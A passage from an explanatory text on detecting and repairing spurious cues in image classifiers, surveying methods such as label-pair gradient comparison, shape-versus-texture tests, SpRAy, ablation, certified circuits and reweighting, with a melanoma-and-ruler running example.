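Searching for groups of errors fails when the wrong cue causes no errors in the available images. If every photograph with a ruler in a hospital's collection shows a melanoma, a classifier that relies on rulers makes no mistakes on these photographs, so no group of errors stands out. Zhang and colleagues, who exposed the lipstick classifier's flaw, looked for this kind of flaw inside the network instead. Their method uses the training images and some common-sense rules about which labels should depend on the same features, and it needs no test images.

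### Comparing the features behind two labels

The method applies to a CNN that predicts several labels, such as "smiling" and "black hair":

1. Run a training image through the network and record the activations x of one convolutional layer.
2. Calculate the gradient of each label's score with respect to these activations. Close to this image, the score is a linear function of x, with the gradient as its weights.
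3. For each label, select a small number of activations that are enough to reproduce its score. The selection is the same for all images and minimizes the average of (v · x + β − score)² plus a penalty on the number of activations kept. Here v is the gradient with the unselected entries set to zero, and β is a constant.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the weights v₁ and v₂ of two labels: (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ × ‖v₂‖).
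5. Repeat this for all training images that have at least one of the two labels, and compare the distribution of the cosines with the one people would expect.

A cosine near 1 means the same features raise both scores, and a cosine near −1 means features that raise one score lower the other. Suppose a layer has three activations, for the mouth, the eyes and the hair. If "smiling" has the weights (1, 0, 0) and "black hair" has (0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0, as it should be for unrelated labels. If the network has learned to use the eyes for both, the weights might be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1), and the cosine is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

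To state what they expected, Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs of CelebA labels into types, from "definitely negative" (black hair and blond hair) to "definitely positive". They judged 597 of the 780 possible pairs, 549 of them as "not related". The expected distribution P for each type is a bell curve with the average and variance of the cosines of all pairs of that type. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the observed distribution Q departs from it:

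KL(P‖Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

If 90 percent of the cosines should lie below 0.2 but only half do, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37. Identical distributions would give a divergence of 0. A label's average divergence over all its judged pairs indicates how badly the network has learned that label.

The method derives its bell curves from the network it examines, so it assumes that most pairs are free of faults. If the network used the eyes for half of its labels, the expected values would shift and hide part of the fault.

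### What the method found in AlexNet

In the AlexNet trained on CelebA, "wearing lipstick" and "double chin" were among the four labels with the largest divergence. Yet the network's error was below average for both labels, at 4.5 percent for "double chin."

Zhang and colleagues look for pairs of attributes whose average cosine differs by more than 0.2 from the value people expected. If the average lies between −0.2 and 0.2, they call the pair a "blind spot", meaning that the network has not encoded an expected relationship. (The term usually means a group of images with many errors.) If the average lies outside that range, they call the pair a "failure mode", meaning that the network encodes a relationship it should not. A network that wrongly links smiling to black hair, for example, should do badly on people who have only one of the two, and the method reports whichever of these combinations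 is rarer in the training data.

Predicted failure modes can be checked on test images. The table shows how much less accurate the network was, in percentage points, on the reported combinations than on ordinary images. The baseline picks rare combinations from the label statistics alone, without using the network. SUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Failure modes | Zhang and colleagues | Label statistics |
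|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 33.59 | 13.73 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 17.83 | 8.45 |
| SUN, top 40 | 29.68 | 27.47 |
| SUN, top 50 | 26.87 | 23.67 |

Looking inside the network was clearly worthwhile for the faces. For the scenes, counting labels would have done almost as well.

Another experiment suggests why counting how often a cue appears in the training data can be insufficient. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of labels, removed between a quarter and all of the training images in which the two labels differed, and trained 70 networks on the remaining images. Adding images back usually reduced the divergence, but the bias in the network was not proportional to the bias in the data. A slight imbalance between "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" had a large effect on the network, while the same treatment of "male" and "oval face" had little. A hospital that finds rulers in 14 percent of its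 photographs therefore cannot calculate from that figure how much its classifier relies on them.

### Who decides which labels belong together

The method depends on the expected relationships being right, and some of them are debatable. Three of the five blind spots in the CelebA network were missing positive links between "attractive" and earrings, necklaces and neckties. Many people would not want a network to learn those links. In the scene network, the largest blind spot was a missing negative relationship between foliage and man-made things, but a tree-lined street contains both.

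Zhang and colleagues call the choice of true relationships an open problem. Rosy cheeks and lipstick, for example, often go together but are only indirectly related. Neckties and moustaches are also indirectly related, because both are associated with being male. Labelling that pair "not related" makes the method report a network that uses one to predict the other. Someone who accepts such context can label the pair "positive" instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out pairs where neither answer is trustworthy. A single wrong judgement should do little harm, because each label's score averages over many pairs.

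A more practical obstacle is that the cue must be one of the network's outputs. A classifier that only separates melanomas from moles has no score for rulers to compare, so the hospital would have to use altered images or explanations of individual predictions.

### Setting shape against texture

Altered images can separate two cues that normally occur together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of this kind, which examined whether CNNs recognize objects by shape, as many researchers believed, or by surface patterns such as fur.

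Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but they had not been trained on such images, so the result did not show which cue they normally used. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to combine the shape of one category with the texture of a different one. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from pictures of objects and textures that all the networks had recognized correctly before the pictures were combined.

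The measure of shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers)

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and CNNs on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for a ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. They concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet strongly favour texture.

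The preference for texture is not built into the architecture. Training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a random painting raised its shape bias to 81 percent. A network has little need to learn shapes to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70 percent of them, but for only 10 percent of the retextured ones.

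### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design of this experiment:

- The texture also carried colour and local shapes, such as contours, so an answer that matched it need not have been due to texture.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture had more influence than the shape.
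- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

The first objection is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues explicitly counted a picture filled with many bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. The second is the most serious for a claim about CNNs, because it offers an explanation other than a general bias toward texture for why the networks classified by texture. The third could explain some of the difference between people and networks, but not why the networks classified by texture.

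Burgert and colleagues also argue that the experiment measures which cue wins when cues conflict, not how much the network needs each one. Suppose a network adds 1 to a category's score for the right shape and 2 for the right texture. A cat with elephant skin scores 1 for "cat" and 2 for "elephant", so texture always wins. But if the texture is missing, the correct category still scores 1 and every other category 0, so the network still classifies every image correctly without texture.

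They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and for local shape they used a 6 by 6 grid. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

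| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

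The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28 percent with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Training also has a large effect, since a modern training procedure more than doubled the 28 percent figure for the same architecture. Burgert and colleagues cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which similarly reports that texture bias depends more on the training objective and on how the training images are altered than on the architecture.

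The result also depends on the kind of image. In the same tests on ResNet-50s trained from scratch, removing colour hurt performance the most on most of the medical datasets, while the networks relied more on texture for satellite and aerial images. Relying on either cue is not necessarily a fault. Dermatologists also use colour, so a skin classifier that needs it may be working as intended.

### Problems with both tests

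Shuffling removes local shape, but it also creates sharp edges between the pieces and can move background into the object. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results, so some of the drop to 28 percent could come from the artificial edges. Modern training often covers or mixes parts of images, so the modern ResNet-50 may score higher partly because it was trained on damaged images.

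A more fundamental problem is that nobody knows whether the two changes were equally strong. If shuffling destroys more of the information about the category than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further even in a network that uses both cues equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image by simple hand-designed features, without a neural network, and calculate how well these separate the categories:

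J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

The damage from a change is then 1 − J(altered) / J(original). If J falls from 3 to 1.5, the damage is 0.5, whatever the kind of change.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and applied a wavy distortion to suppress shape, each at varying strengths, and compared the results where the two did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. Matching the damage changed the conclusion for EfficientNet. At one fixed setting, it kept 75.5 percent of its accuracy with the blur and 72.7 percent with the distortion, but it lost more from the blur when the damage was similar.

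This does not fully restore the original claim. Jiang and colleagues replaced both of the main alterations that Burgert and colleagues had used, so part of the reversal may come from the new alterations rather than the matching. Their blur also weakened outlines, reducing one measure of shape to 57 percent of its original value. An alteration may also damage hand-designed features more or less than it damages the features a CNN could use.

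Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the conflict images are hard to recognize. When networks could output any of their labels instead of only the 16 categories, their outputs matched the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent. People agreed poorly on the textures, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial share of the images seemed hard to recognize.

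Kim and colleagues also criticize the shape bias score because it is a ratio. A network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. The score can also rise because a network gets worse at textures.

Their own test uses separate images for each cue, with ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize by texture, such as strawberries. Each image's score is 1 divided by the position of the correct label in the network's ranking, and the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average score for that cue's images. For example, positions of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Separate averages for shape and texture show whether a network is good at both. A ResNet-50's relative preference for texture was 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict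 images. But the new images contain no conflict, and the shapes and textures belong to different categories, so the test shows how well a network can use each cue on its own, not which it would follow if they disagreed.

The dispute has not settled whether CNNs in general rely on shape or texture, but a hospital doesn't need that answer to test its own classifier for a specific cue, such as a ruler. Adding a ruler to a photograph of a benign mole shows whether the ruler can change the classification to melanoma. Covering the rulers in photographs of melanomas shows whether the classifier still identifies the melanomas without them. The hospital can also cover an equal area of skin in the same photographs to check whether any effect comes from losing the ruler or just from covering part of the image.

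### Grouping heat maps to find shortcuts

These tests require a suspected cue. To find one, a tester could look through heat maps of individual predictions, but a collection may have thousands of images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heat maps automatically. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. SpRAy has four steps:

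1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Link each heat map to the ones most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the table of links to decide how many groups there are.

For example, with three completely separate groups, the first three eigenvalues are 0 and the fourth is larger, so a clear jump after the third value suggests three different ways of recognizing the class. A person then looks at a few images from each group.

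Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to images of horses in PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and the remaining two highlighted a small line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted this text onto a photograph of a car, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

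That classifier was an older type, based on Fisher vectors. A CNN trained on the same photographs relied on the horses themselves, and its prediction hardly changed when the text was removed. But SpRAy showed that the CNN used a different shortcut, recognizing some aeroplanes by the padding added at the borders to make the images square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the CNN's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

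SpRAy compares where the heat lies, so it may split a single cue into many small groups if the cue's position varies. It split the source text into two groups because the text appeared in different places in upright and wide photographs. The text was always near a corner, but a ruler can lie on any side of a mole, at any angle, so SpRAy may split it into more groups. A cue that covers the whole image, such as a colour tint, may not form a distinctive heat map.

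*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by plotting its clustering results as a two-dimensional map that a person can search for unusual clusters. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a misleading cue, which many repair methods need to know. They found that SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between cue and label. As in the lipstick case, those rare images matter most. They nevertheless know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

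### Can explanations reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Success stories such as the source-text case do not show how often a tester would miss a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees or identified dog breeds.

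To confirm that a network had learned to rely on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if its prediction switched to the cue's class in more than 85 percent of cases, and as sound only if it switched in fewer than 10 percent of cases for every cue.

They then compared heat maps from both kinds of network. The table shows how closely the heat maps for images with a tag resembled a perfect map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical:

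| Method | Bone age, flawed network | Bone age, sound network | Dog breeds, flawed network | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the difference between the two cases was small or even reversed. A hospital that sees a ruler highlighted in a map could therefore easily conclude that a sound classifier relies on the ruler when it doesn't. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

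TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it did not detect the blur. When the planted cue was not among the tested concepts, the scores for the other concepts were similar in flawed and sound networks. Influence functions placed more training images containing the cue near the top of their rankings, but only when the test image also contained it.

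Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of the participants knew that there might be a misleading cue. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
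|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the flawed network, but the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. With influence functions, people were just as hesitant about the sound network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed network. The snow in the wolf experiment was much easier to notice than the cue this flawed network relied on.

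Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the explanations lack the information or people fail to see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple artificial images. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed or a sound network, and tested it on networks it had not seen. The classifier was right for 72 to 83 percent of heat maps, 80 to 89 percent of explanations by influential training images, and 71 to 74 percent of explanations by concepts, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

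The explanations therefore do contain evidence of the flaw, often in a form that people cannot perceive. However, the classifier had been trained on examples of the same planted cue, so this did not test whether it could detect an unknown one. A hospital checking a skin classifier has no collection of classifiers with and without the flaw to use as training examples.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

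More recently, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built SAIA, a language-model agent that writes small programs to experiment on a vision model (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*). SAIA can look up the images with the highest scores, generate new ones, edit existing ones and record how the score changes. It doesn't need access to the network's internals.

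Given a class such as "teddy bear", SAIA proposes features that might affect the score, tests them and settles on a description. It then checks the description as follows:

1. A separate language model writes captions for two sets of pictures. Both show teddy bears, but only one set has the suspected feature, such as a classroom.
2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them.
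3. If the two sets do not differ enough in their scores, SAIA looks at the exceptions and starts another round of experiments.

In the teddy bear case, pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest whether or not the children were in a classroom, so SAIA revised its description. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted flaws of 18 types. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector for a feature such as a beach, and lowered the object's score if that feature was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better than those of MAIA, a similar agent without the final check, and better than the best of ten attempts by such an agent. The advantage was moderate when a language model compared the descriptions with the true flaw. For the stronger flaws, it chose SAIA's description 59 to 62 percent of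 the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Ten more models depended on two features. When both had to be present, as in a detector for wooden benches on beaches, SAIA found both in 80 percent of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20 percent, probably because it stopped after finding the first. MAIA never found both. A skin classifier that responds to either rulers or ink marks would pose the same problem, and if a hospital removed only the rulers from its images, the classifier would still respond to the ink marks.

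SAIA also found unplanned dependencies in widely used models. YOLOv8, an object detector for road scenes, gave pedestrians higher scores near crosswalks, and CLIP recognized scientists more readily in traditional laboratories. These findings are more relevant to real networks than those from the planted flaws, because a rule added by a second detector is simpler than anything a CNN is likely to learn from data.

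Like LINE and UNBOX, SAIA depends on an image generator, so for skin lesions a hospital would do better to have it select and edit real photographs. SAIA also did worse on flaws that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that gives men higher scores. Li and colleagues suspect that this is due to confirmation bias in the language model. An agent investigating a skin classifier would probably test for rulers and hairs, which medical papers often describe, but might never test for a cue that nobody has written about.

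## Confirming a diagnosis by intervention, and repairing the network

SAIA checks its descriptions by changing photographs. A tester with access to a network's activations can also change the network itself, which is necessary for testing a claim about a particular filter. Suppose that a filter in a skin classifier is labeled "ruler", a probe detects rulers from the same layer, and heat maps of false alarms highlight the ruler. The classifier could still ignore rulers. The next layer may give the filter a weight of zero, the probe shows only that the information is present, and Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps mark a planted tag even in networks that do not rely on it. Each finding is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests whether switching the filter off changes the diagnosis of photographs with rulers.

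### Switching off filters

Researchers call this test ablation:

1. Measure accuracy separately for each class and for any suspicious group, such as moles with rulers.
2. Set the filter's whole feature map to zero for every image, without changing any weights.
3. Measure accuracy again.
4. Repeat the test with randomly chosen filters from the same layer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier mistakes 40 percent of moles photographed with rulers for melanomas. If switching off the "ruler" filter lowers this error rate to 15 percent, while switching off random filters leaves it between 38 and 42 percent, the result supports the label. The drop would not be evidence for the label if switching off random filters lowered the rate just as much.

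Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether the filters that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how selective each filter is for one class:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the filter's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. Averages of 6 and 2 give a selectivity of 0.5. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, so removing selective filters tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units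 may be misleading, but they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as rulers.

They also measured damage as the average error over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few of them. If removing a filter destroys accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes and leaves the rest unchanged, average accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at classes separately and found that removing one unit often seriously damages accuracy on a few of them. A unit's selectivity predicted its importance for specific classes reasonably well.

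*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* gives a clear case. Its authors, Bau and colleagues, ranked the 512 filters in a late layer of a scene classifier by how much each one's removal hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The table shows the effect of removing the highest-ranked filters together:

| Filters removed | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All scene classes (chance: 0.27%) |
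|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |

General damage cannot explain this result, because accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. The pattern also held beyond ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important filters for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0 percent on average. They also found that filters important to only one class, or to none, matched labelled concepts less well than filters important to several classes.

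Ablation could also serve as a rough check for memorization when a tester has no spare test images, and it needs no labels for filters. Morcos and colleagues removed more and more filters in random order and recorded how fast accuracy on the training images fell. It fell faster in networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, robustness to filter removal had a correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. This evidence comes from simple datasets, however.

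### Why an ablation can mislead

A filter may look unimportant because another one does the same job. Suppose filters A and B both output 1 when a ruler is present, and the melanoma score is min(1, A + B). Switching off either filter alone leaves the score at 1, but switching off both lowers it to 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites such redundancy as a reason why studies that remove single units may have reached conflicting results. A tester should therefore also remove all filters with similar labels or responses as a group.

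The opposite error occurs when the ablation puts the network into a state that no real image produces. Suppose a filter's activation a always lies between 4 and 6 on real images, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 3 − a). The neuron then outputs 0 for every real image. Setting the filter's activation to zero makes the neuron output 3, and the effect on the rest of the network reveals little about how the network normally works.

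Replacing the activation with its average, 5, would avoid the problem here, but not always. A filter that outputs 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never outputs. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. For the ruler case, the tester can get a more realistic replacement by photographing the same mole with and without a ruler, then copying the filter's activations from the photograph without the ruler into the network's run on the photograph with it.

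Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn a feature. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need selective units and sometimes perform better with fewer of them. This finding is useful for designing a network, but it does not tell a hospital what its existing classifier relies on.

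### Circuits and their stability

A prediction usually depends on many filters. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough for a particular behaviour, such as recognizing crocodiles. A program can find a circuit by scoring every filter on a set of crocodile photographs, keeping the highest-scoring share in each layer and setting the rest to zero. If the remaining network still recognizes crocodiles, the circuit is sufficient.

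The result can depend heavily on the photographs. Swapping a few of them for equally good ones may produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this instability by repeating the search:

1. Start with 50 photographs of a class and delete each one with a probability of 60 percent.
2. Find a circuit from the photographs that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
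4. Keep only the filters that a statistical test shows to be in the circuit more than 95 percent of the time.

A filter found in 95 percent of the circuits is guaranteed to remain in a majority of them if any one photograph is removed or replaced. Each photograph is present in 40 percent of the runs, so changing it can alter the outcome in at most 40 percent of them, which leaves the filter in at least 55 percent. Changing two photographs could alter the outcome in 64 percent of the runs, so the majority would no longer be guaranteed. Even after one change, the filter might not reach the 95 percent threshold again.

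The table gives results for 100 classes in a ResNet-101, or for the six of them included in the collection of new settings. The ordinary circuits come from a single search with the same scoring method.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects in new settings | 20% | 73% | 93% |
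| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On the ordinary photographs, the certified circuits reached their best accuracy with 34 percent of the filters, and the ordinary circuits needed 70 percent.

The circuits score so much higher than the whole network because Anani and colleagues tested each one only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100 percent. Removing filters that support other classes therefore raises the score even if the circuit can no longer distinguish a crocodile from a lizard. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, they also tested the circuits on the same images they had used to find them. The gain also depends on how the search scores filters. With scoring by average activation, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose only from 80 to 82 percent.

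For diagnosis, the filters that drop out of a circuit are as informative as those that stay. In the circuit for "digital watch", the dropped filters responded mainly to hands, wrists and other things that appeared in only some of the photographs. This suggests a way to separate occasional context from the object itself, but it would fail in the most dangerous case. If nearly every melanoma photograph contained a ruler, a "ruler" filter would be in nearly every circuit and would be certified.

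### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Methods that group activations, such as sparse autoencoders, can capture a lot of activity that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CODEC to group contributions to the output instead. In its simplest form, a contribution is an activation multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. A filter with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1.5 contributes 3, more than a filter with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0, which contributes nothing.

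For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients to calculate how much each filter in a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Each of the autoencoder's features, which they call modes, is a set of filters that tend to contribute together.

They then found the mode that best matched each class and removed its most important filters. For the spider class "black widow", they used two modes, and removing 2 percent of the layer's filters greatly reduced accuracy on that class with little effect on others. When they kept only the selected filters, the network could recognize little besides the target class. Across the 1,000 classes, modes made from contributions identified the necessary filters more reliably than modes made from activations, so fewer filters had to be removed to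 eliminate a class.

Only the ablation is causal evidence. The contributions are estimates from gradients, despite the paper's title. The modes also came from the same collection of photographs used for the test. A hospital could adapt the method by looking for a mode that is active when a ruler is present, then removing its filters and counting false alarms.

Melander and colleagues built their modes from positive contributions only, which matters for such a test because a mode cannot include filters that push the score down.

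### Background information that partly cancels

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026, preprint) examines how a network can keep information about the background in its filters and still base its answer mostly on the object. Filters that push in opposite directions are central to the proposed explanation.

Shu first tested whether background information is present in the network. In 1,024 photographs of birds, he blended a faint natural texture into the background and left the bird unchanged. He divided the filters of a ResNet-18 layer into four non-overlapping groups. Each group's response to the texture was more similar to that of all the other filters when both responses came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.56 to 0.60 in one layer and about 0.4 in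 a later one. Background information was therefore present throughout the layer. These comparisons used 16 directions in activation space, which captured 42 percent of the response in the earlier layer and 14 percent in the later one.

The second experiment used a ResNet-18 that recognizes breeds of cats and dogs. Its class score is a weighted sum of 512 filters, so each filter's contribution to a change in the score is its weight times its change in activation. Let P be the total contribution of the filters with positive weights and N that of the filters with negative weights. Shu calculated

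R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²)

If a change to the background gives P = 3 and N = −2, the two groups mostly cancel, so the score rises by only 1 and R = 1/13, or 0.08. If P = 3 and N = 2, the groups reinforce each other, and R = 25/13, or 1.92. A value of 1 means the groups neither cancel nor reinforce each other.

Over 444 photographs, R averaged 0.91 for changes to the background and 1.09 for changes to the animal. The cancellation was mild, and absent in 178 of the photographs. Shu also reports that random divisions of the filters gave R values about 0.79 higher for the background. This is weaker evidence than the contrast between background and animal, because dividing filters by the sign of their weights tends to produce opposing groups in any network.

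The background can matter more even when cancellation is stronger. When Shu blurred the photographs, R fell from 0.91 to 0.62, but a measure of the background's net effect rose by more than half and accuracy dropped from 88 to 26 percent.

Ablation can therefore strengthen the effect it was meant to remove. In the example with P = 3 and N = −2, switching off the negative group would triple the background's effect. Someone who finds a few "ruler" filters and removes them could make a classifier more sensitive to rulers. Shu tested the idea in a vision transformer by weakening the response of one group of units to the background by 10 percent. The background's effect on the choice between one pair of classes grew, while its effect on the choice between another pair shrank. Weakening a second group had the opposite effects. All the changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 on the scale of the raw class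 scores, so they support the direction of the prediction but not its practical importance.

### Ways to repair a network

After an intervention confirms a flaw, the next step is to correct it. Zhang and Zhu made this the fourth of their five directions. As an example of training with rules, they cite work on text by Zhiting Hu and colleagues (2016), in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher" and logical rules form part of the training objective. Under one rule, a word tagged as the continuation of an organization's name cannot directly follow the first word of a person's name.

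A rule for the skin classifier might be that a ruler in the image must not change the diagnosis. This rule is harder to write down because the network has no output for rulers, so methods for images express it through something they can calculate. Delzer and Bender describe the main options.

The first is to penalize attribution in forbidden regions. Someone outlines the rulers, and further training minimizes

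(classification error) + λ × (attribution inside the outlines)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This takes a lot of labelling, and it inherits the faults of the attribution method. With a score such as min(1, 2r), whose gradient is zero for a fully visible ruler, a penalty based on gradients would find nothing to correct.

A second option is to suppress the ruler's concept direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of photographs without rulers, a method called P-ClArC replaces each activation a with

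a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

For v = (1, 0), a = (3, 2) and z = (0.5, 1), the result is (0.5, 2). Every photograph now has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use that value to detect rulers. But the method changes the activations of all photographs, including those without a ruler. If a genuine sign of melanoma lies along (0.6, 0.8), the classifier also loses the part of it that overlaps with v. A gentler variant, RR-ClArC, trains the network to be less sensitive to changes along v instead of editing the activations, and it can apply this correction to selected classes only.

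Other methods change how much different images count. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a set with equally many images from each group, for example moles and melanomas with and without rulers. Group DRO trains on all the images but gives more weight to groups with large errors. This can fail if a large network memorizes the few images in a rare group, because their training error is then zero and the extra weight has no effect. Strong regularization and early stopping help prevent this.

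Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images. A generator changes each training photograph just enough to flip the prediction, and an expert checks the result. If only the ruler has changed, the expert keeps the original diagnosis and adds the new photograph to the training set. CFKD works even if the collection contains no moles with rulers, whereas DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group. However, it requires a generator that can produce convincing skin images.

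### Accuracy before and after

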